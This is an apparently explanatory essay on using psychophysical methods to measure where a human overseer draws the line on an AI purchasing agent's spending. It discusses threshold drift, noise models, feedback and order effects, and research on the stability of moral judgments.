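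Response times are easy to record, and very short ones help identify careless answers. An overseer who judges a 30-word description after one second has almost certainly not read it. Long times are ambiguous, since the overseer may have been thinking hard or looking at their phone. A wrong key press after careful reading will have a normal response time. An undo button is the simplest protection against such slips, because the overseer knows which answer they meant to give.

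When these checks don't settle whether the refusals are sincere, the company has to decide which mistake it would rather make. If it treats a 3% refusal rate as sincere, the limit is $34, and the agent will ask about some purchases unnecessarily. That is usually the better choice if the money can't be recovered. If the rate is 6% and the refusals are sincere, no spending limit will bring objections below 5%, and the agent needs a rule about what it buys as well as how much it spends.

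## What if the overseer's boundary changes over time?

The methods so far assume that the boundary stays fixed during the measurement. But an overseer who judges purchases for an hour may get tired or become used to large sums, and over several weeks they may change their mind. Psychophysicists call any such change in the psychometric function nonstationarity. It often distorts the slope and the confidence interval while leaving the estimated 50% threshold looking reasonable, so an experimenter who checks only the threshold can easily miss it.

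### Drift within a session

Suppose the purchasing agent's overseer starts a session with a threshold of $100 and gradually becomes more lenient, ending at $400. Their β is 5 throughout, so at any given moment they are as consistent as the overseer in the running example. If the experimenter shows every sum equally often from start to finish and fits one curve to all the answers, the threshold comes out at $200, the average on the log scale. But the curve is too flat, because the overseer refused most $200 purchases at the start and accepted most of them at the end. The larger the drift, the flatter the curve:

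| Threshold during the session | Apparent 50% threshold | Apparent β | Apparent 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 throughout | $200 | 5.0 | $52 |
| $141 to $283 | $200 | 4.9 | $50 |
| $100 to $400 | $200 | 4.5 | $44 |
| $50 to $800 | $200 | 3.6 | $31 |

A $44 limit is needlessly strict for an overseer whose threshold has just risen to $400, since they now refuse only 5% of purchases at $103. If their threshold had instead fallen from $400 to $100, the fitted curve would be the same, but they would now refuse about 15% of purchases at $44.

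In *Observation of time-dependent psychophysical functions and accounting for threshold drifts*, Doll, Veltink and Buitenweg (2015) studied this problem in experiments on feeling weak electric pulses, where thresholds can rise continuously over ten minutes. They simulated sessions of about 240 responses in which the threshold stayed constant, rose steadily, or rose quickly and then leveled off. They repeated each simulation 10,000 times and analyzed the responses in three ways.

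The static procedure fits one curve and ignores time. The second procedure, which they call relaxed, adds the time t of each response:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂t

The threshold at time t is then −(b₀ + b₂t)/b₁, which can rise or fall at a constant rate. The third procedure fits the same equation to a moving window of 25 responses (the current one, the 12 before it and the 12 after it). The window moves forward one response at a time, producing a series of thresholds and slopes.

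All three procedures recovered the average threshold. The static procedure underestimated the slope whenever the threshold drifted, so a consistent observer with a moving threshold looked like an inconsistent one. The relaxed procedure corrected this when the drift was steady but not when it leveled off. The moving window gave a good average slope in every case.

Doll and colleagues also reanalyzed data from two people whose thresholds had clearly changed. For one of them, the static procedure gave a threshold of 0.56 milliamperes, while the relaxed procedure gave one that rose from 0.09 to 0.95 over the session. The slope was about 1.7 per milliampere with the static procedure, 7 with the relaxed one and 16 with the moving window. The true slope is unknown, and fits to 25 responses can easily come out too steep by chance, but the static procedure's slope is almost certainly too low. The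 second person's threshold rose, fell and rose again, which a straight line can't describe.

The moving window is less precise at any given moment because it uses so few responses. For an overseer with β = 5, the 95% interval from 25 ideal judgments extends by a factor of 1.4 in each direction, compared with 1.12 from 240. Doll and colleagues therefore suggest using the window to see how the boundary drifts, then switching to the relaxed procedure if a straight line looks reasonable.

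Substantial drift can go undetected in a short session. If the boundary moves steadily and every judgment falls exactly on it, the standard error of the total movement is √12 times the standard error of the average threshold. With β = 5, the boundary has to move by a factor of about 3.5 to be typically detectable with 25 judgments. The factor is 1.9 for 100 judgments and 1.5 for 240. Finding no significant effect of time in 25 judgments is therefore only weak evidence that the boundary stayed still.

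### Why more answers may not help

Drift and other fluctuations also make the results look more certain than they are. In *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann (2011) simulated observers whose behavior changed during the experiment and found that the usual confidence intervals were too narrow. Collecting more trials did not fix this. They proposed widening the intervals by a factor based on how far the data scatter around the fitted curve, and this worked for almost any number of trials and for the kinds of change they tested.

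The beta-binomial model, which Schütt and colleagues built into their software for fitting psychometric functions, shows why extra trials can fail to help. The standard analysis assumes that an overseer has a fixed probability p of refusing a given sum. In the beta-binomial model, this probability varies at random around p from one block of judgments to the next, where a block is a set of judgments of the same sum. A parameter η, between 0 and 1, sets how much it varies. The variance of the refusal rate in a block of N judgments is

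[η² + (1 − η²)/N] × p(1 − p)

The second term in the brackets shrinks as N grows, but the first does not. However many judgments the block contains, it can never provide more information than 1/η² independent judgments:

| Judgments in the block | Worth if η = 0.1 | Worth if η = 0.2 | Worth if η = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 8 |
| 400 | 80 | 24 | 8 |
| No limit | 100 | 25 | 8 |

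An η of 0.2 means that the overseer's probability of refusing at $200 varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A small movement of the boundary is enough to produce this, such as a threshold that typically moves between about $166 and $240. If the threshold moves that much from day to day, 400 judgments made in one day locate the usual boundary no more precisely than 25 judgments would if it never moved.

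In tests on 489 data sets from vision experiments, Schütt and colleagues found little or no extra variation in most, an η near 0.2 in only a few, and no η above 0.35. *Self–other discrimination in face recognition depending on personal familiarity* (2026), which used the same software, reports values below 0.0001 for every participant. People can apparently be quite steady in perception experiments, although the software's prior favors an η of zero unless the data suggest otherwise.

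The beta-binomial model is also limited when the boundary moves, because it lets the refusal probability for each sum vary separately, while an overseer in a strict mood will probably be stricter about all sums at once. When Schütt and colleagues simulated an observer whose threshold wandered slowly, the model's 95% intervals contained the average threshold less often than for the other observers they tried. Across those observers, the figure ranged from about 75% to 98%. The intervals were still better than those from the standard analysis.

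The model can also miss a steady trend. If the overseer refuses most $200 purchases in the first half of a session and accepts most in the second, pooling the answers into one block gives a refusal rate of about 50%, which hides the change. Schütt and colleagues recommend presenting the cases in random order and, if there is no sign of a trend, pooling all the answers to the same case within a session.

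They also point out that estimating η requires about ten blocks or more, with several judgments in each, but an adaptive method may show each case only once. They suggest limiting the method to a small set of levels. A staircase that doubles or halves the sum already does this, while QUEST could present purchases of $184, $179 and $191 without ever repeating one. Rounding the sums QUEST chooses to a few fixed values would lose little precision.

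### Answers that depend on earlier answers

An overseer's threshold can also move from one case to the next. For example, someone who has just approved a purchase may feel that they should be stricter with the next one. Adding the previous answer to the logistic curve allows for this:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(x − α) + ωr

Here r is 1 if the overseer refused the previous purchase and −1 if they accepted it. The overseer tends to repeat their last answer if ω is positive and to switch if it is negative. With β = 5 and ω = 0.5, the threshold is about $159 after a refusal and $252 after an acceptance.

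Fründ, Wichmann and Macke (2014), in *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions*, used a longer version of this model that included a person's answers on the previous seven trials and the correct answers for those trials. They applied it to 187,051 trials from 22 people in four vision and hearing experiments. The usual checks showed no sign of learning or fatigue, but earlier trials significantly influenced 19 of the 22 people. Earlier trials accounted for an average of 13.7% of the variation the model could explain on difficult trials and 1.4% on easy ones. For one person, the figure on difficult trials was 48.2%.

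People tended to repeat their previous answer in a yes/no listening task, which has the same form as an overseer's judgment, but tended to switch answers in a task about small differences in brightness.

Despite this, correcting for earlier trials lowered the estimated thresholds by only 3% on average. The shifts in the two directions mostly cancel out, leaving the curve slightly flatter. By Fründ and colleagues' approximation, the slope in the simple model above falls by a fraction of about 0.2ω², which is 5% for ω = 0.5. They warn that the effects could be larger in untrained people and in adaptive experiments, and most overseers would be untrained and tested adaptively.

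In a staircase, the previous answer also determines the next sum. An overseer who tends to repeat answers may refuse several times in a row and push the sum far down, so the staircase swings widely around the threshold. If the overseer tends to alternate answers, the staircase stays unusually close to the threshold and the overseer looks more consistent than they are. Interleaving two staircases weakens this link, because the previous answer often belongs to the other staircase.

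A cautious limit is more vulnerable because the rule that raises the sum only after 14 acceptances in a row depends on long streaks, which are more common if each acceptance makes the next one more likely. With ω = 0.5, the staircase would settle a little above $60 instead of at about $51. Bak and Pillow mention including past cases and answers in the model to reduce such problems. The simple version needs only one extra parameter, so it is worth trying whenever there are a hundred or more judgments. The experimenter's choice of cases can also shift the boundary, which is a separate problem.

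### The same questions on different days

Moral psychology offers the closest evidence on how people's judgments change over days. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and whether anyone depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients or their features in a different order. The researchers analyzed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated descriptions.

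Individuals repeated their own answer about 99% of the time on pairs that almost everyone agreed about. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time, according to the paper's summary. The averages for the four individual controversial pairs range from 10% to 14%. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated pair.

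Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer on answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10. These departures were most common when a person's other answers suggested that they gave the two patients similar priority.

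*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. It analyzed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. Each session again had 60 pairs, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the features favored different options.

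Both teams also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often two sessions' models predicted the same choice. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, models of the same person from different sessions predicted the same choice about 80% of the time, only slightly more than the 73% to 75% for models of different people. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same person fell as the time between sessions grew.

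These percentages come from laypeople choosing between hypothetical patients, so they may not apply to a manager judging an AI agent's purchases. The choices also have no severity scale. But the studies asked the same people the same questions on several days, which nobody appears to have done for judgments of AI behavior.

### Did the boundary move?

Changed answers alone do not show that a boundary has moved. The overseer in the running example has a fixed threshold of $200, but departs from their usual answer 10% of the time for $73 purchases and 18% for $100 purchases. The wider range that Keswani and colleagues found, 6% to 20%, corresponds to purchases between $56 and $106. A fixed boundary with an ordinary slope could therefore produce the main figures of both studies. It would also explain why people changed their answers most often when the choice was close.

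Some of the evidence from the fitted models is weak for the same reason. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted models to sessions from a simulated person who applied the same rules every time. Those models agreed 88% of the time, compared with 80% for real people, and the researchers took the gap as evidence that real people change how they decide. But the simulated person never made a noisy choice. A real person with fixed priorities who sometimes chose inconsistently would also score below 88%, and the comparison doesn't show how far below.

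Keswani and colleagues report that the weights of the least stable participants shifted more and more over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and total shift. The total shift is the sum of the squared changes from each session to the next, so it can only grow. Random errors in the estimated weights would make it grow even if the participants' priorities never changed.

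The fall in agreement over time is better evidence that the boundary changes. If the boundary is fixed and the noise is constant, two sessions a week apart should agree as well as two sessions two days apart. Keswani and colleagues found a small but statistically significant correlation of −0.12 between the time gap and agreement. The gaps also differed between people, so some of the correlation could reflect differences between those who took long breaks and those who took short ones.

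A second result supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later answers. For the 153 people with the least stable answers and models, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training in three of four comparisons, and the fourth fell just short of significance. Constant noise would make the model wrong equally often in every later session. Growing boredom could also raise the error rate, but it should also make even neighboring sessions agree less and less toward the end of the study.

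The more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Random noise is unlikely to produce this trend, though fatigue could. The results suggest that some people's priorities shifted within about a week, but most of the changed answers could still be noise around a fixed boundary.

For purchases, an experimenter can test for movement more directly by checking which way answers change. Noise turns acceptances into refusals about as often as the reverse, while a rising boundary mostly turns refusals into acceptances. If an overseer judges the same 60 purchases on two days and changes 15 answers, 12 of them toward acceptance, noise alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3.5% of the time. The experimenter should choose which purchases to repeat without looking at the first answers. Repeating only refused purchases would make the overseer seem more lenient,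 since a refusal can only change to an acceptance.

If the boundary moves only between sessions, people should contradict themselves on repeated questions more often between sessions than within one. Keswani and colleagues showed their repeated pairs twice per session, so this can be checked in their data. Suppose a single overseer's threshold varies between days with a standard deviation of 0.2 log10 units, a factor of about 1.6. They would then contradict themselves on a $200 purchase 41% of the time within a day and 50% between days. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require around 500 pairs of answers of each kind.

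Fitting a threshold to each session uses the answers much more efficiently. With 50 ideal judgments on each of two days and β = 5, an experimenter could typically detect a change in the threshold by a factor of 1.4. The experimenter should estimate one slope for both days but a separate threshold for each. Fitting a single curve to both days' judgments would make the estimated slope too shallow, as Wallis, Baker and colleagues (2013) warn in *The slope of the psychometric function and non-stationarity of thresholds*, a study of contrast vision.

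### Which boundary should the agent follow?

Suppose the tests show that an overseer's threshold has risen from $200 to $400 in a month. The company then has to decide which limit to give the agent. Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice depends on why the threshold changed. They call a change legitimate if it comes from new values or from further experience and reflection, and say an AI system should follow it. They say the system should ignore changes caused by tiredness, wandering attention or the time of day, which they consider noise.

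Both kinds of change can look identical in the answers. Participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been saving effort, in which case their earlier, more careful answers would be the better guide. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them as they went along, in which case their later answers would be better. Keswani and colleagues see this as a basic limitation of learning from choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

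The purchasing overseer could have become more lenient because the agent has made sensible purchases for a month, which is a good reason to trust it with more. They could also have stopped reading the descriptions carefully. Or their budget could have grown, in which case the measured boundary would need to change whenever the budget does.

The timing of a shift can help identify its cause. A boundary that rises during each session and returns to its old level the next morning suggests fatigue. One that stays at the new level after a break more likely reflects a change of mind, although it could also reflect a lasting habit of approving everything. A few catch trials, such as a duplicate payment, would help distinguish a change of mind from that habit.

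The company can follow the overseer's latest view because the overseer is responsible for the agent's actions now and knows more about the agent than they did a month ago. But the overseer formed their earlier view before the agent's requests could wear down their resistance, which is a reason to prefer that one. The company can also show the overseer both sets of answers and ask which limit they endorse. Their choice would be closer to what Irving and Askell had in mind as the ideal answer, the one a person would give with enough time and information. People may defend their most recent answer, though, so it would help to show the two sets without dates.

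For money that the company can't recover, a sensible default is to lower the limit as soon as the overseer becomes stricter. If the overseer becomes more lenient, the company raises the limit only after they have confirmed the new one on another day.

Statistical methods can favor recent answers automatically, but this makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the overseer judges 25 purchases a week and each week's answers count half as much as the next week's. No matter how many weeks this continues, the weighted average will be no more precise than an average of 75 equally weighted judgments. Keswani and colleagues note that giving more weight to recent answers suits legitimate change, while methods designed to tolerate noisy answers suit random inconsistency. Using either method where the other is needed would do harm.

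An overseer's answers may vary even when their boundary hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients may pick a different one each time without changing their strategy. An overseer could be just as indifferent about whether the agent asks before spending $200. If so, the exact threshold matters little to them, though it may still matter to others affected by the purchase.

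### One long session or several short ones

If the boundary varies at random from day to day, a company usually wants its average over many days. Let s be the standard deviation of the daily threshold in log10 units. With N ideal judgments divided equally among K days, the variance of the estimated average is

s²/K + 4/(β²N)

The second term is the ordinary sampling error from earlier. More judgments reduce it, but only more days reduce the first. The table shows the factor by which the 95% interval extends in each direction for 120 judgments with β = 5:

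| Days | s = 0 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.62 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.36 |

If s is 0.1, the threshold typically differs from its average by a factor of about 1.26, and spreading the judgments over four days instead of one narrows the interval from a factor of 1.62 to 1.32. An experimenter who tests on only one day would not notice that the interval is as wide as 1.62, because the usual calculation would still give 1.18.

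Each extra session has a cost, because the overseer has to make time for it, reread the instructions and settle into the task. If this costs as much as c judgments, the best number of judgments per session is

n = 2√c / (βs)

With c = 10 and β = 5, this gives about 25 judgments per session for s = 0.05 and 13 for s = 0.1. Nobody appears to have measured s for overseers of AI systems, and 13 judgments are too few to show much about a single day. Sessions of 25 to 30 judgments are therefore a reasonable starting point, and a company that can collect about 120 judgments should spread them over four days.

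The four sessions should repeat some purchases so the experimenter can check which way the answers change. With thirty ideal judgments, one day's threshold has a standard error of 0.073. If the boundary never moves, the standard deviation of the four thresholds will exceed about 0.12 only 5% of the time. For a staircase, which extracts about two-thirds as much information from each answer, the cutoff is about 0.14. If the standard deviation exceeds the cutoff, the experimenter should collect any further judgments on additional days. Otherwise the experimenter can extend the existing sessions, though four days are too few to rule out modest movement.

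A hierarchical model can make better use of short sessions. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* (Rouder and Mehrvarz, 2026) describes such models for groups of people. Each person's estimate moves part of the way toward the group average, and noisy estimates move further. In a response-time example with ten observations per person, this reduced the average error from 71 to 60 milliseconds. The company can apply the same calculation to an overseer's sessions, treating them as the group, which keeps one odd session from having too much influence on the estimate of the boundary for that day.

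Day-to-day variation also lowers the cautious limit. With a threshold of $200, β = 5 and s = 0.2, the overseer refuses 5% of $52 purchases on a typical day, but more than that on average, because strict days add more refusals than lenient days remove. Averaged over all days, the overseer refuses 5% of purchases at about $42. A company whose agent makes purchases every day needs this lower figure, and has to measure on several days to find it.

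If the overseer is available only once, the experimenter can split the session in two, with a long break between the halves, and include time in the fit. This can reveal fatigue but not how the boundary varies between days, so the company should treat the width of the reported interval as a minimum and arrange a short repeat measurement before it raises the agent's limit.

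## Do the questions themselves move the boundary?

An overseer may approve a $150 purchase after judging several $5,000 ones, but hesitate over the same purchase after an hour of judging $10 ones. The boundary then depends partly on which purchases the experimenter shows the overseer, in what order and how often. The form of the answer may matter too, since rating a purchase from 1 to 7 is a different task from accepting or refusing it.

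### When unacceptable cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that closely resembles an overseer's task. In it, 84 Harvard students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, one at a time. Other people had already rated the proposals on a seven-point scale, and the researchers used the average ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give study participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

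Half of the students saw a constant mix, with about a third of the proposals unethical. For the other half, that share fell in steps to about 4% after the first 96 proposals. These students rejected ambiguous proposals more often in the last 48 trials than in the first 48, while the students with a constant mix did not change. The difference between the groups was statistically clear, with an interaction of 5.10 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 3.09 to 7.10). This number combines the effects of group, trial number and ethics rating, so it doesn't show how far the boundary moved along the ethics rating scale.

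Levari and colleagues found the same pattern in perception. When they made blue dots rarer, students began to call some purplish dots blue. In a study of 39 students, the shift appeared even though the researchers had warned them that blue dots would become less common. In another study, of 91 students, the researchers told some to give the same answer each time they saw the same color, and offered some of those $10 for being among the five most consistent. The interaction, which measures the shift, was 22.0 without the instruction, 27.8 with it, and 15.3 with both the instruction and the prize. The prize group shifted less, but the shift was still far from zero. Making blue dots more common moved the boundary the other way.

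Range-frequency theory, a model from the 1960s, offers one explanation. As Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe it, people judge a stimulus partly by its position between the smallest and largest they have seen, and partly by its rank among them:

J(x) = w × (x − min)/(max − min) + (1 − w) × (share of cases below x)

Suppose the purchasing agent's overseer refuses any purchase for which J exceeds a fixed level. If the test spreads sums evenly from $1 to $10,000 on the log scale, a level of 0.575 puts the boundary at $200. Now suppose that nine in ten purchases are below $100, and that the overseer keeps the same level:

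| Weight on rank (1 − w) | Boundary |
|---|---|
| 0% | $200 |
| 10% | $142 |
| 20% | $96 |
| 50% | $44 |

The weights are only examples, but they show that even a modest tendency to judge purchases by rank could matter more than the sampling error from 100 judgments.

The theory doesn't explain everything. Albrecht and Spektor note that the shift appears in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that social expectations also play a part. They also trained a small neural network to sort stimuli while one category became rare. The network shifted the opposite way, toward the common category, as models that minimize errors usually do. People who are told whether their answers are correct often shift toward the common category too.

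### Feedback can reverse the shift

In visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in a luggage scan, people usually miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change consistently. This drop in willingness was larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial. The largest drops came from small studies, a sign of publication bias, so the true average is probably smaller.

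Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of feedback directly in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. Their analysis covered 51 people who judged 600 colored dots with feedback and 600 without. Half of the first 200 dots in each set came from the blue end of the scale, and the share then fell to 10%. Once blue was rare, people called fewer dots blue if they were getting feedback and more dots blue if they weren't.

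The researchers suggest that people monitor different things in the two situations. Without feedback, people notice that they keep answering "not blue" and may suspect they have become too strict about the word. With feedback, they learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less often.

A second experiment replaced the dots with shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded. Feedback had the same effect, but the opposite shift appeared only in people who did the no-feedback task first. Those who had just received feedback kept the stricter standard they had learned from it.

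The effect of feedback can last a day or more. Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) collected judgments of skin lesions from 803 people. A set of images with feedback influenced how readily people reported cancer in the next set, and the length of the delay between sets made no significant difference. Sets without feedback had little effect on the next one.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) extended the comparison to experts. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that can indicate leukemia. The researchers analyzed data from 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, and reduced the share of blast cells from 50% to 20% during each set of images. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast cell, though the experts changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed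 significantly.

Strictness therefore rises less dependably without feedback than it falls with feedback. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found more false alarms without feedback when targets were rare in a visual search task, but no reliable change in misses. The 2025 blood-cell study suggests that the rise is most consistent for stimuli, such as colors, that have no clear standard for comparison. Judgments of acceptability also lack such a standard, so the ethics experiment is probably a better guide to overseers than the blood-cell study.

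### A balanced test and an unbalanced job

None of these experiments involved people overseeing AI, so applying their results to a spending limit is an inference. A staircase aimed at the 50% point shows the overseer purchases that they refuse about half the time, whereas a sensible agent in ordinary use might propose an unacceptable purchase only once in 20 requests.

If the overseer reacts like the students on the ethics board, they will be stricter at work than in the test, and the measured boundary will be too permissive. Suppose the threshold is $200 in the test but $150 at work. With β = 5, the overseer would then refuse about 9% of $52 purchases instead of the expected 5%.

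Feedback at work could have the opposite effect. An overseer who learns after every decision that the purchase was justified may become more lenient, and a boundary measured without feedback would then be too strict. In practice, feedback is often one-sided because the overseer hears about approved purchases that went wrong but rarely finds out whether refused ones would have been useful. It is hard to predict from the experiments which way this would move the boundary.

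Feedback during the test causes a different problem. For a dot, the experimenters could define "blue" as beginning halfway along the scale, and the 2021 study found that feedback made different people's curves converge on that definition. Marking overseers' answers about purchases as right or wrong would teach them a limit instead of measuring the one they already have. It is safer to confirm only that the computer recorded the answer.

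A staircase aimed at the 5% threshold produces a mix of cases much closer to ordinary work. This may partly justify the extra judgments needed to measure the cautious limit directly. However, most of the purchases would be near $52, so the overseer would see few large ones to compare them with.

### Ratings depend on what else people have in mind

The experimenter could ask the overseer to rate how wrong each purchase is, instead of asking for a yes or no. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) shows in nine experiments how misleading such ratings can be. People rated a humiliating prank as at least as immoral as a war crime involving murder, probably because ratings are relative, just as a dog can be big for a house pet but not for a mammal.

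This result disappeared when people instead compared each act with an explicit benchmark, a psychophysical method called magnitude estimation. The change of method also reversed the interpretation of an earlier study on moral luck, the question of whether people deserve blame for consequences outside their control.

For the purchasing agent, the benchmark could be an unapproved $500 order of office chairs with a score of 100. The overseer could then give 50 to a purchase that seems half as bad. This gives the scores a shared reference point, but the experimenter still has to ask whether a purchase that scores 50 is acceptable.

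Magnitude estimation can also be less reliable than simpler methods. *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways of measuring how acceptable 300 sentences sound to English speakers, and repeated the measurements both with the same people and with new ones. The two most stable measures were ratings on a five-point scale and a scale calculated from choices between random pairs of sentences. Both needed fewer people than magnitude estimation, even though the magnitude estimation task included a reference sentence worth 100.

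The comparison suggests that ordinary ratings can be consistent when everyone sees a similar range of cases, but it did not include yes/no answers, and judging grammar differs from deciding whether an agent may spend money. Consistent ratings can still be misleading, because people who all stretch the scale in the same way will agree with each other and with their own earlier answers.

In a simple model of the overseer, 19 perfectly fine-grained ratings would be worth about 25 yes/no answers at the threshold. The overseer forms an impression of each purchase equal to its severity plus random noise from a logistic distribution, and refuses the purchase if the impression is above their boundary. The refusal rate then follows the curve from the running example. A perfectly fine-grained rating would reveal the impression itself, and its Fisher information about a shift in location would be β²/3,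 compared with β²/4 for a yes/no answer at the threshold.

The gain from using ratings instead of yes/no answers is larger far from the threshold, where those answers reveal little but a perfect rating would be as informative as anywhere else. But the calculation treats the rating scale as fixed and assumes the experimenter knows which rating corresponds to a refusal. If the overseer's use of the scale depends on the other purchases in the test, the extra precision may be in measuring the scale instead of the boundary.

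Choices between pairs avoid the problem of people using numbers differently. But they can't locate the point where refusal begins, as the $100 and $500 purchases showed. The experimenter could instead use them to rank behaviors that have no natural unit, such as reading different kinds of private files, by severity, and then ask yes/no questions about behaviors along that ranking.

For purchases, it is probably best to ask for a yes/no answer and then a rating. The yes/no answers determine the boundary, and the rating helps choose the next amount to ask about, much as Levitt suggested using confidence early in a staircase. If the ratings drift while the yes/no answers stay the same, the overseer has probably changed how they use the rating scale.

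### Going up is different from coming down

The order of the cases can also affect moral judgments. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. When people judged the less severe of two wrongs first, they readily condemned the more severe one more strongly. When they judged the more severe wrong first, they often condemned the lesser one just as strongly.

The proposed explanation is that calling something less bad can look like excusing it, which reflects badly on a person's character. The asymmetry was larger for wrongs that seemed especially important to condemn, so an overseer might show little of it for printer paper but much more for an agent that reads employees' private messages. These experiments measured how strongly people condemned an act, so the effect on a yes/no boundary is again an inference.

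If the effect carries over, a descending series of cases would make the overseer look stricter. After refusing a $5,000 gift card, they may be reluctant to accept a $500 one. Random inconsistency makes the overseer look more lenient, because it ends a descending series too early. The two errors could cancel out and produce a convincing result for the wrong reason.

### Is there a fixed boundary to find?

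Philosophers use a sorites series, which runs in small steps between two clear cases, to ask whether vague words have sharp boundaries. For example, nearly every overseer would accept a $1 purchase and refuse a $10,000 one. Few would claim that adding one dollar could make an acceptable purchase unacceptable, yet an overseer who answers yes or no at every step has to switch from yes to no somewhere.

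If the boundary were fixed and the answers free of noise, the overseer would switch answers at the same sum whether the sums were rising or falling. They might instead stick with their first answer for longer, and so switch at a higher sum when the sums rise than when they fall, which researchers call hysteresis. The opposite pattern, in which people abandon their first answer early, is called enhanced contrast.

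Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, looked for hysteresis by showing people colored squares that changed gradually from green to blue or from yellow to orange, but found enhanced contrast instead. This effect appeared when people chose between two color names and when they answered yes or no about one name, but not when they matched the colors. This suggests that order affected how people applied the words more than how they saw the colors.

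The researchers explain the effect by distinguishing between strict and tolerant uses of words. A borderline square counts as both green and blue in the tolerant sense, but as neither in the strict sense. Similarly, an overseer might be unwilling to call a $200 purchase clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable, but could reasonably describe it as either "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

An experimenter can mistake noise for such an effect. If each series ends at the first changed answer, an overseer with a fixed curve will seem to show enhanced contrast, as in the earlier averages of $157 going up and $255 coming down. To avoid this, the experimenter can continue each series to the end and fit a separate curve to all the answers in each direction. If the overseer's curve is fixed, both fits estimate the same true threshold.

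This check takes about 380 judgments to usually detect a 1.4-fold difference between the two directions. Each direction needs the equivalent of about 50 judgments made exactly at $200. A series that doubles the sum from $10 to $5,120 has ten purchases, which together carry about as much information as 2.7 such judgments, so each direction needs 19 complete series. Repeating the same series so often could itself change the answers, so it would be better to vary the purchases and spread the series over several people or days.

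If the thresholds differ, for example $160 when the amounts go up and $250 when they come down, the overseer's boundary varies within a range depending on the order of the questions. The company should report both figures instead of averaging them and presenting the result as exact. It can base the agent's limit on the lower figure when the money can't be recovered. Adding "ask me first" as a third answer, as QUEST+ allows, would also let the overseer mark the range directly.

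An overseer who judged each purchase only by its size relative to the others in the test would have no fixed boundary. They would refuse the larger purchases whether the test ran from $1 to $100 or from $100 to $10,000. A staircase could settle almost anywhere, depending on where it started. Real overseers probably fall between this extreme and a fixed limit, since most people have some idea of what a dollar is worth. The practical question is how much the threshold changes when the experimenter changes the range.

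### Repetition can soften a judgment

A staircase often returns to the same sums, and an overseer at work may see the same kind of request every day. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) studied such repetition outside the laboratory in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*. They texted 607 Americans headlines about corporate wrongdoing over 15 days. On day 16, participants rated eight headlines they had already seen and eight new ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

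Participants rated the repeated wrongdoings 1.43 points less unethical on average, a small difference on ratings of around 80. The first few repetitions had the most effect. The fitted model predicts that ratings fall about 0.6 points between the first and second viewings, and 2.2 points between the first and sixteenth. Participants also felt less angry about the repeated headlines, and this appeared to explain much of the drop in ratings.

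The headlines described serious wrongs, such as a flight attendant slapping a baby, and participants continued to condemn them. An unapproved $200 purchase is closer to most people's boundary, where a small change in feeling could alter a yes/no answer. Repetition could also affect judgments of a routine purchase less, because the purchase provokes little anger to begin with. These ratings don't show how far the spending threshold would move.

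Repetition would tend to raise the boundary, while the rarity of unacceptable cases would tend to lower it, at least without feedback. The threshold could therefore look stable because the two effects cancel out. An experimenter can check for the effect of repetition by mixing familiar cases with new ones of the same severity. If the overseer accepts more of the familiar cases, the new ones give a better estimate of the overseer's original boundary.

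### Ways to reduce the influence of the test

The experimenter can keep a few anchor cases on the screen throughout the test, such as one purchase the overseer would certainly accept and one they would certainly refuse. The prank experiments support using an explicit benchmark for ratings, but they don't show that anchors stop a yes/no boundary from moving. The overseer should choose the anchors before the first question, because an example supplied by the experimenter could act as feedback about the right answer.

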